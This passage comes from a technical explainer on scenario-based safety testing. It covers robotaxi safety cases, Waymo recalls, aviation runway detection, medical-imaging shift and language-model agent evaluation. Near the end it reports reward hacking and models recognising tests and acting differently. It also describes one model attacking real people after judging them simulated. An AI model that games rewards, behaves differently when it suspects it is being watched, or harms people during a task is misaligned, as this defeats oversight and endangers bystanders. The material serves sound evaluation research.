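| 10 | 83 m | 5.7 m/s² |

The car can brake at about 7 metres per second squared, so it stops in time in all three cases. It has to brake only slightly harder if it waits for three frames, but considerably harder if it waits for ten, which gives a driver behind less time to react.

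If the car has no lidar, or its software has filtered out the reflections as spray, the outcome depends on the cameras and perhaps the radar. The lorry's driver may be walking back to warn traffic, as the driver did in Taiwan, and the detector may recognise him even though it misses his vehicle. The car would then brake for him, as he is closer than the lorry.

The car has stopped in a live motorway lane at dawn, and other traffic may be approaching at full speed. It switches on its hazard lights and contacts a remote operator, who can see what the object is and check whether the hard shoulder is clear. If it is, the car can move there or drive slowly past the object. If the shoulder is blocked, the car has to stay where it is and rely on drivers behind to notice it.

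## Residual risk in safety cases, regulation and robotaxi service

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has tested a car, fixed what the tests found and added run-time monitors. Before the car carries passengers, someone has to decide, based mainly on the safety case, that this risk is low enough. Hazards can still come to light only after the cars are in service, as several did at Waymo in 2025 and 2026.

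### From a limit on crashes to a limit on missed obstacles

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims below it support it, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. The tree also records assumptions and context, such as the ODD. A small diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped, meaning nobody has supported it yet.

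Suppose the main claim limits collisions with stationary obstacles to one per 100 million km, and the car meets such an obstacle in its lane every 25,000 km on average. The car may then hit only one of the 4,000 obstacles it meets over that distance. If the engineers assign half of this allowance to perception and the rest to planning and braking, perception may miss its reporting deadline for at most one obstacle in 8,000. For the overturned lorry, that deadline is 1.7 seconds.

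| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports familiar obstacles in time | Recorded, simulated and staged tests | Test scenes may affect the network differently from real ones |
| Perception reports unfamiliar obstacles in time | Trials with objects absent from the training data, fleet records, tests of the monitor | There are few such objects, and each is new only once |
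| The car brakes for every obstacle reported in time | Simulation and track tests | The planner may give another goal priority |

Ordinary tests can support the claim about familiar obstacles, but misses of unfamiliar ones alone can exceed the limit. In the earlier example of a fleet that recorded 2,000 objects in its lane, about 1.5% of further objects, or 120 in every 8,000, would be of a new kind. If perception misses 1% of those, it misses 1.2 in every 8,000 objects and exceeds its limit of one, even if it never misses a familiar obstacle. To stay within the limit, it must miss fewer than one unfamiliar obstacle in 120. By the rule of three, the developers would need to test it on about 360 new kinds without a miss to support that claim.

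Developers have to acknowledge unknown scenarios in the safety case. They can state how often they expect new kinds of obstacle, what failure rate they assume for them and how little data they have. If they instead add an assumption beside the main claim that the scenario library covers the operational design domain (ODD), the argument would look complete. It would still omit unlisted scenarios, such as an overturned lorry, without anyone having judged their risk acceptable.

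### Rules for deciding on release

A fixed risk target is the easiest rule to state. The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed for a test fleet, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half their figure for American traffic. Engineers can divide such a target among the parts of the car, as in the example above. But they can't confirm it before release, because they would need 750 million miles without a death under the rule of three. A fleet covering 4 million miles a week would take more than three and a half years to drive that far.

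Another rule requires the car to be safer than a human driver. This appeals to the public, and developers can test it sooner if they compare injuries instead of deaths. The result depends on which drivers they compare the car with. Suppose drivers in a city average ten serious crashes per 100 million miles, and sober, attentive drivers average six. A robotaxi with eight would meet the rule if compared with all drivers, but not if compared with only the sober, attentive ones.

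Developers will have too little crash data at release to satisfy either rule with high confidence. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose a positive trust balance, which would allow a release with less statistical confidence if the developer combines a practicable amount of testing with engineering rigour, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from the cars in service. Rigour includes following the safety standards and building a sound safety case. In a good safety culture, an engineer who finds a serious problem can delay a launch, whatever the schedule.

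Field feedback comes from safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. For the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm", the indicator would count how often a car leaves early. If the count exceeds its limit, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone. Developers can therefore spot the problem long before it would appear in crash statistics.

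The weakness of positive trust balance is that it is hard to fail. Nobody knows how to measure safety culture or how much rigour makes up for missing miles, so a company in a hurry could use the rule to justify a release on weak evidence. Other road users also bear the risk while the company learns. Still, this rule suits unknown scenarios better than the other two because it treats surprises as expected and includes the developer's response to them in the assessment.

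### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules on automated driving as two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. This is a company's set of procedures for finding and assessing risks and deciding what to do about them. Manufacturers must also write a safety case, which has to demonstrate that the driving system can perform the entire driving task safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation.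 Because the safety case is about a particular product rather than the company, a software update can invalidate it without changing the management system.

The simulation tools used to produce some of the evidence must meet credibility criteria, which are directly relevant to whether a network responds to simulated scenes as it does to real ones. Cars must also store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor the cars in service and report on them. SOTIF already calls for field observation, but an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

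The duty on scenarios is more modest. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on the draft guidance, reproduces wording under which the manufacturer describes its approach to selecting scenarios "to cover the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" its system will encounter. The manufacturer therefore chooses the scenarios and explains the choice. An overturned lorry is foreseeable after the crash in Taiwan, so an assessor could fairly ask which tests cover it. No assessor can ask about an object that nobody has thought of. For such objects, the rules rely on general safety requirements and reporting after launch.

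China told the working group that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, so the draft is a minimum in at least one large market.

### How the EU regulation compares

The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 in August 2022 and has since amended it. Its original text has mostly the same components as the UN rules but is more specific in two ways.

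| | UN rules, 2026 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, original text |
|---|---|---|
| Required level of safety | At least that of a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| Scenarios | The manufacturer explains how it selects them | An annex lists a minimum set, and the manufacturer adds others that suit the ODD |
| Company processes | Audited safety management system | Audited safety management system |
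| Simulation | Credibility criteria | Credibility assessment |
| After launch | Monitoring and reporting | Monitoring and reporting |

The listed scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in, give an authority specific situations to test, and developers can also train for them. The figure of 10⁻⁷ is a suggestion derived from European accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is no more dangerous than comparable transport. The figure counts deaths from any cause, so in principle it includes deaths from unknown scenarios.

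Neither text specifies how many scenarios are enough, how often a perception network may miss an object, or how much of the total risk may come from scenarios the manufacturer has not identified. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply and still have quite different residual risks.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, raised a related objection when the US regulator asked for comments on the UN draft. It accepts the careful human driver as a general concept but says the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. It also wants someone other than the manufacturer to examine the safety case, which could otherwise become an "unreviewed self-attestation". In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to show whether an automated vehicle detects and responds to people and objects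 as well as a human driver would.

The objection is a good one, but a vision test would have the same problems as scenario tests. A published set of objects would soon enter the training data, and a secret set would still contain only objects the examiners had thought of. Independent review seems more promising, because a reviewer can challenge an assumption such as "the library covers the ODD" without supplying the missing scenario.

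Consumer Reports also asks companies to report how many miles their cars drive under automation and whether a remote operator was involved in an incident. Both requests are relevant to Waymo.

### School buses

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees safety mainly by investigating defects in vehicles already on the road. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that requires no garage visit. Waymo owns its cars and can update them itself, often before it files the recall.

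American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed such a bus while children were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably already occurred.

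Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, December 2025). Its cars have a feature meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system could treat a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

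The car had recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly, but its prediction was wrong, and its planner ranked getting out of the way above staying where it was. The priority feature and the school-bus rule already existed, and the behaviour appeared when an update to one module changed what another module did.

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company's field safety committee decided to deploy a fix outside the normal release schedule, and every car had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo reported 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

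Waymo was confident in the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The Austin school district had by then recorded 19 illegal school bus passings, according to The Robot Report. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, and in one case a student was still in the road.

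One later case had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

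The November fix had changed the planner's priorities, but it could do little about a wrong answer from a remote assistant. A safety case that relies on remote assistance therefore has to include the assistant's error rate. A better rule might have kept the car stopped while its cameras showed an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant said.

Five of the six vehicles that passed that bus had human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo may look acceptable here by the standard of the average driver, but it does not meet the standard of a competent and careful driver.

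### The query after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of occurred after Waymo said it had finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

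The statement that most of the incidents occurred after the fix may sound worse than it is. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. Nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, and the fleet's weekly mileage about doubled. Even excluding the school holidays, over four fifths of the incidents would have occurred after the fix if the rate had not changed. A bare majority would therefore mean the rate had fallen considerably.

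The update was supposed to stop the behaviour, but incidents continued. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation is issued only if someone notices the violation, and schools were closed for part of the period. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo, one of the best-resourced developers, prepared for freeways partly with simulation. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company generated synthetic scenarios by varying its car's behaviour, the actions of others and the environment, which is the scenario-library method.

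In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

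Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. The first is a failure of perception or interpretation, and the second is a failure of planning. Interpretation means working out what detected objects imply, such as that a row of cones closes a lane. Even if a detector finds every cone, the car may still treat the gap between two of them as an opening.

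The remedy addressed both causes. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also made more use of information about planned closures and expanded remote assistance. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the remedy as under development, whereas Waymo's later filing dates the first updates to 16 June. This is probably because the letter acknowledges a report from 12 June, before those updates. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

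*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. These incidents led to the California ban and the nationwide halt to freeway trips mentioned earlier. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, but no software remedy exists yet.

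Nobody outside Waymo can tell from these counts whether the June software helped. There were 13 events before it and 11 after, but neither the June filing nor the press reports on the November recall give the cars' freeway mileage, the missing denominator that Consumer Reports complained about.

The incidents also came in clusters, with all 13 of the earlier events happening on three dates. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, others may repeat the mistake at the same place, whereas after one human driver misreads them, the next may read them correctly. The 13 events are therefore closer to three independent observations. A single closure that the software misreads can also put several cars among road workers in one night.

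### Police hand signals

Waymo filed its second November recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where someone was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. NHTSA describes the defect as a car possibly stopping for an officer's hand signal and then failing to remain stopped, according to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The defect affects software that predates an update dated 17 September 2026. The updates were complete by 6 November.

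It isn't clear from the public accounts which module failed. Most likely, the system dropped the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. That would be a failure of interpretation, because an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. The system has to store such an instruction for much longer than the few missed frames a tracker can bridge.

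A test for this defect needs an officer, a stop signal and an obstruction that blocks the view at the wrong moment. Since the six-layer model omits occlusion, an engineer has to add it deliberately. A library could easily contain dozens of variations of "officer directs traffic at junction" with different lighting and uniforms, but none in which a passing lorry blocks the view.

### Conflicting vehicle counts

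Reports on these cases give different fleet sizes, mostly because they refer to different sets of cars.

| Action | Date | Vehicles | Driving systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall | December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation with the affected software |
| Construction-zone recall | June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway driving |
| School-bus query | November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles in the query |
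| Closed-lane and police-signal recalls | November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth and sixth generations |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles. That is the same figure as in June, so the report probably repeated the older recall's figure. The 4,488 in Rivers' article matches the figure published from NHTSA's notice. The query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, perhaps because some cars have left service. The counts overlap heavily, so adding them would count many cars several times.

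### What failed, and whether a library would have held it

A further recall, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. The table compares all four hazards. Its last column is a judgement about a reasonably thorough scenario library, since Waymo has not published its own.

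| Hazard | What failed | Foreseeable? | Would a library have held it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | Prediction and planning at first, a remote assistant's answer in the January case | Yes, on any school day | Yes, but a test could end too early |
| Flooded roads | Planning, after the car had detected possible flooding | Yes | Probably, with speed and depth as parameters |
| Closed freeway lanes | Recognition of the zone, planning, or both | Yes, and some closures were planned | The category yes, every arrangement of cones no |
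| Police hand signals | Probably interpretation, after the view was blocked | Yes | The officer yes, the obstruction less likely |

Unlike the overturned lorry, each of these hazards belongs to a category that an experienced driver could name in advance, and in at least three of them the car had detected the important thing. They are therefore poor evidence for a heavy tail of strange objects. They are more relevant to the second premise of the scenario argument, that the car behaves similarly throughout a category, and to how engineers define a pass.

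A car could stop correctly for a school bus or a police officer's signal and then leave too soon. A test that ends a second after the car stops would pass the defective software. To catch the defect, the test has to continue until the bus retracts its arm or the officer waves the car on. The early ending is easy to correct once someone notices it, but no coverage measure based on tags would reveal it.

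Recalls, however, reflect only some failures. Regulators hear about a hazard when a camera on a bus records it or a construction crew complains, and they can group incidents only if they recognise a common feature. If a network misses one strange object in one city and a different one elsewhere, the failures may never lead to a recall. An earlier recall is closer to the lorry case. NHTSA describes 1,212 Waymo systems whose software could let the car hit chains, gates and similar barriers, which are thin objects that a sensor or network may easily miss. NHTSA does not say in its description whether the cars had failed to detect them.

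Waymo's handling of these cases was mixed by the standard of positive trust balance. Its monitoring found the first school-bus incident within weeks of the release, and the company promptly restricted freeway driving twice in the spring, which is the kind of response Koopman and Wagner want. But it kept serving school districts while its fix was unproven, and its cars entered closed lanes for more than a month in the autumn before the state intervened. Learning from the field reduces risk only if the company also limits the cars' exposure until it knows whether a fix has worked.

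### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its recall record. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's claims that it has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians. By September 2026, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

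The last figure, a 95% reduction, is based on only about three serious crashes, as estimated earlier. Comparable human drivers would have had about 60 over the same distance. For three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, which implies a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the figure of 60 is right. Even if human drivers would have had only 30 such crashes, the reduction would be at least 70%. The conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes is therefore fairly robust, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

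There is good reason to question the benchmark, because Waymo does its own comparison and the rate at which people would have crashed on the same streets at the same times has to be estimated. Police records miss many minor crashes, so estimates are less certain for those than for serious ones. The limits already described, on deaths, snow and new software, also apply here.

A robotaxi fleet can have a low average injury rate and still have a serious weakness in one situation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA opened an investigation. One injury barely changes a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles, whatever the investigation finds about how the car should behave near schools.

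The recall incidents barely affect the crash rates either, because almost none of them ended in a collision. In ISO 21448 terms, they are hazards that did not lead to harm. School districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 school-bus passings between them, and no report mentions an injured child. Such passings would not appear in a company's injury statistics until a child was hit. The lack of reported injuries is also limited reassurance, because by the rule of three, 25 passings without an injury show only that the chance of injury in each is probably below 12%.

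California's regulators acted on freeway driving after 11 incidents in which nobody was hurt, on the grounds that Waymo's cars were repeatedly entering places where people were working. Waymo's crash rates are good evidence that its service has prevented injuries overall, but regulators could not have used them to predict whether its cars would keep out of closed lanes.

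## Scenario-based evaluation of other AI systems

The four-premise argument for scenario libraries can be made for any learned system, not only for cars. The developer can list the system's conditions of use, test a selection of situations and argue that the rest carry little risk. Aviation, medical imaging and language-model agents each make different premises harder to defend.

### Aviation guidance on learned components

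Authorities approve conventional aircraft software largely by checking that its instructions meet the requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is difficult for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mainly on data rather than instructions. EASA therefore relies on "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the trained network. Its guidance so far covers systems that assist people or work alongside them.

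In driving, the ODD usually describes the whole vehicle. Under EASA's three-step approach, developers also define an ODD for the learned component. They first write a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and for what. They then define the operational domain of the overall system, and finally a separate ODD for the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the network. Werner and Christensen (2026) turn these steps into a working procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

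The last step is to translate system-level conditions into the component's inputs, because a network that receives only images does not receive the distance to the runway. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, works out how each condition affects the component's sensor data. For a camera, distance determines how large the runway appears in the image. A runway 45 metres wide spans about half a degree of the view from 3 nautical miles, but 17 degrees from 150 metres. The developers can then check whether the training images include runways of every size in that range. Werner records the conditions in tables based on ISO 34503, the driving standard for ODDs, so part of the method used for cars has already been applied to aircraft.

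The rules are unfinished. Werner and Christensen point out that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply its general framework to particular areas of aviation. The industry group writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft still lists it as a draft on its EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

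### Runway detection at unfamiliar airports

Dario and colleagues, whose landing dataset appeared earlier, tested a small network that finds the runway in a camera image. Their ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside a "landing cone", between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side.

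The researchers divided the data by runway because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would put images much like the training ones in the test set. They trained the network on 22 runways and used another five to choose its settings. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one. By this strict standard, the network erred on 20.2% of the images.

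Three monitors were then tested on rejecting the images that the network got wrong. One checked whether the aircraft was inside the cone, another simple image properties such as brightness, and the third unusual activity inside the network. The table is calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
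| Landing cone | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network activity | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught about half of the errors. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the images that passed all three monitors were only slightly safer than the full set. The network had handled most of the rejected images correctly (31% of all images). Some of these rejections are intended, since the cone monitor should reject an image from outside the ODD even when the network is right.

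Dario and colleagues also altered the test images with five types of corruption, each at three strengths. In the heaviest fog, the image-properties monitor caught nearly all the errors but rejected about 95% of the images. With medium-strength frosted blur, the network erred on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The researchers conclude that such monitors would make a safety-critical system unavailable too often. The experiment uses simple components to illustrate a framework, so its results don't show the best that aviation can do.

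The first premise is easier to defend for runways than for roads, because runways are surveyed and finite in number, and a manufacturer could restrict its system to airports where it has tested. Without that restriction, 79 runways are a small sample. Even if the network had detected all 79, we could only conclude, by the rule of three, that its failure rate on new runways is below about 4%.

Pilots also have a good fallback, because they can abandon the landing, climb away and use other instruments. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, the last 3 nautical miles take 77 seconds. But an alarm that first sounds at the inner end of the landing cone leaves the crew only two seconds before the runway, about as long as the car had for the overturned lorry.

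### A new hospital as a new distribution

In medical imaging, a network typically receives a scan and outputs the probability of a disease. When a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, the contrast and noise of the images change but the diseases do not, which is a covariate shift. A hospital may also use a network trained on adults for children, whose bones and organs look different, and an emergency department has more severely ill patients than a screening clinic. If doctors at two hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis, the right answer for the same scan changes, which is a concept shift.

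A label shift, here a change in how common the disease is, can also make a network much less useful. Suppose a network detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, 82% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% have it, that falls to 8%.

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems. Its AUROC fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, the third system.

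The network had probably learned to recognise the hospital. Another network could tell which of the two hospital systems an X-ray came from with over 99.9% accuracy. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every other patient, without looking for disease, gave an AUROC of 0.861. This shortcut raised the score in the ordinary test but did not help in Indiana. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana images included fewer than 40 cases of pneumonia. The networks are also old, but a newer network can learn the same shortcut if its training data contains one.

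A collection of labelled scans from many hospitals, tagged by scanner, body part and patient group, serves as the scenario library. Developers can fill gaps in it much as they would in a driving library, but finer tags soon leave most combinations nearly empty. Pal and colleagues' blind-spot mass of about 95% for hospital admissions illustrates this problem. Because the scans are real, the third premise is less of a problem than it is for simulated roads.

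The second premise fails if developers treat "chest X-ray of an adult" as one category, because results also depend on the hospital. Developers should therefore keep all data from some hospitals out of training, as Dario and colleagues did with runways. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one hospital in 20 would have unacceptable results, they would need acceptable results at every one of 59 randomly chosen hospitals, and few developers have access to that many.

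A hospital can avoid most of this problem by testing the network on its own recent scans before relying on it. A robotaxi company can run a similar test in a new city, but its cars will still meet objects that were absent during the trial, whereas a hospital's scanners and patients change more slowly. If the network seems unreliable, a radiologist can read the scan. Feedback is a weaker point because, although a false alarm usually comes to light at the next examination, a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months or years while the network reads thousands more scans.

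### Test suites for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions, chooses actions such as searching the web or editing files, and reads the results before choosing the next one. To test an agent, developers write a scenario, such as a request to tidy a company's files when one folder has a warning not to delete anything. They run the agent in a simulated computer system, record its actions, and have a person or another language model grade the record.

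Developers group these tests much as engineers group driving scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October model update, has separate sections on whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users when a search tool is broken. Some other tests use simulated users who try to provoke harmful replies about mental health, and others use cases that real users flagged. Each group can contain many concrete situations, so it resembles a scenario category.

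However, AI agents have no agreed counterpart of the ODD. For roads, a standard specifies how to describe lanes, speeds and weather, but an agent's input can be any text on any subject, together with files and web pages that nobody controls. A description such as "office work in English" excludes very little, so a coverage score measured against it would be almost no evidence of completeness.

Users also adapt to the system. People who discover a wording that gets round a model's safeguards will repeat it and pass it on, so a behaviour that occurred in one conversation in a million during testing may be common a week after release. This makes the unseen mass particularly hard to estimate. In driving, overturned lorries do not become more common because a detector misses them. Deliberate attacks pose a similar problem, but the attacker has to be near the car.

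### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, accept much of this criticism. They write that most test suites are too narrow, use unrepresentative prompts and are generally recognisable as tests. Their alternative is to take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour:

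r̂(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[X(hᵢ) shows behaviour c]

Here hᵢ is the conversation up to the cut, X(hᵢ) is the new model's reply, and r̂(c) is the predicted rate of behaviour c after release. Developers don't have to list the situations, because the conversations are a random sample of actual use. They still have to decide which behaviours to count, although they also search the replies automatically for new ones.

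The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It compared the replay with tests based on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Those tests cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Across several releases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the other tests did so in 7. This is good evidence that representative inputs help. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one was about as accurate overall as the replay, because many of the rates hardly changed.

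One replay-based forecast for GPT-5.4 put the rate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, at 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay and the real service, such as in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Over the few months between two releases, imperfect simulation therefore caused larger errors than changes in what users asked. Rendered road scenes pose a similar difficulty.

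The method tests one reply at a time, so it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over a long exchange. Older conversations can also become unrepresentative, because people's use of AI has changed considerably within a few years, according to OpenAI. A random sample also contains few rare events. If none of 100,000 replies shows a behaviour, its rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, but a service that gives a billion replies a day could still produce 30,000 instances in that time.

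### When the system may recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure.

Tests of an image detector assume that being tested does not itself change the detector's output. If a lorry on a test track and one on a motorway produce the same pixels, the detector gives the same output. Simulated images can mislead it, as the earlier comparisons showed, but it has no representation of why someone is showing it a lorry. A language model can infer the purpose of a situation from small clues, such as an implausibly convenient password file, and that inference can affect what it does next. It may therefore behave differently in two situations that developers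 regard as equivalent, because only one looks like a test.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The developers will measure a rate of 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests reduces the statistical uncertainty in that figure but doesn't correct the bias. Test recognition can bias every scenario family in the suite, whereas a poor simulation of rain affects the rainy scenarios.

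Cars have also behaved differently in tests than on the road, but only because people programmed them to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Training can cause a language model to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

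A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would fear. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. Tests can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too reassuring, and developers can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction for their own model.

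The opposite mistake can hurt people directly. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was repeated in simulation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

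Replaying real conversations makes it harder for models to recognise an evaluation, because it removes most of the clues. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising an evaluation about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional tests. Replay is harder for an agent that works for hours with live websites and files, since each of these needs a convincing copy.

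### The cases compared

| | Driving | Runway detection | Medical imaging | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers list the conditions? | Roads and weather, but not every object | Mostly, for approved runways and a fixed approach path | Mostly, by scanner, body part and patient group | No, unless they restrict what the agent may do |
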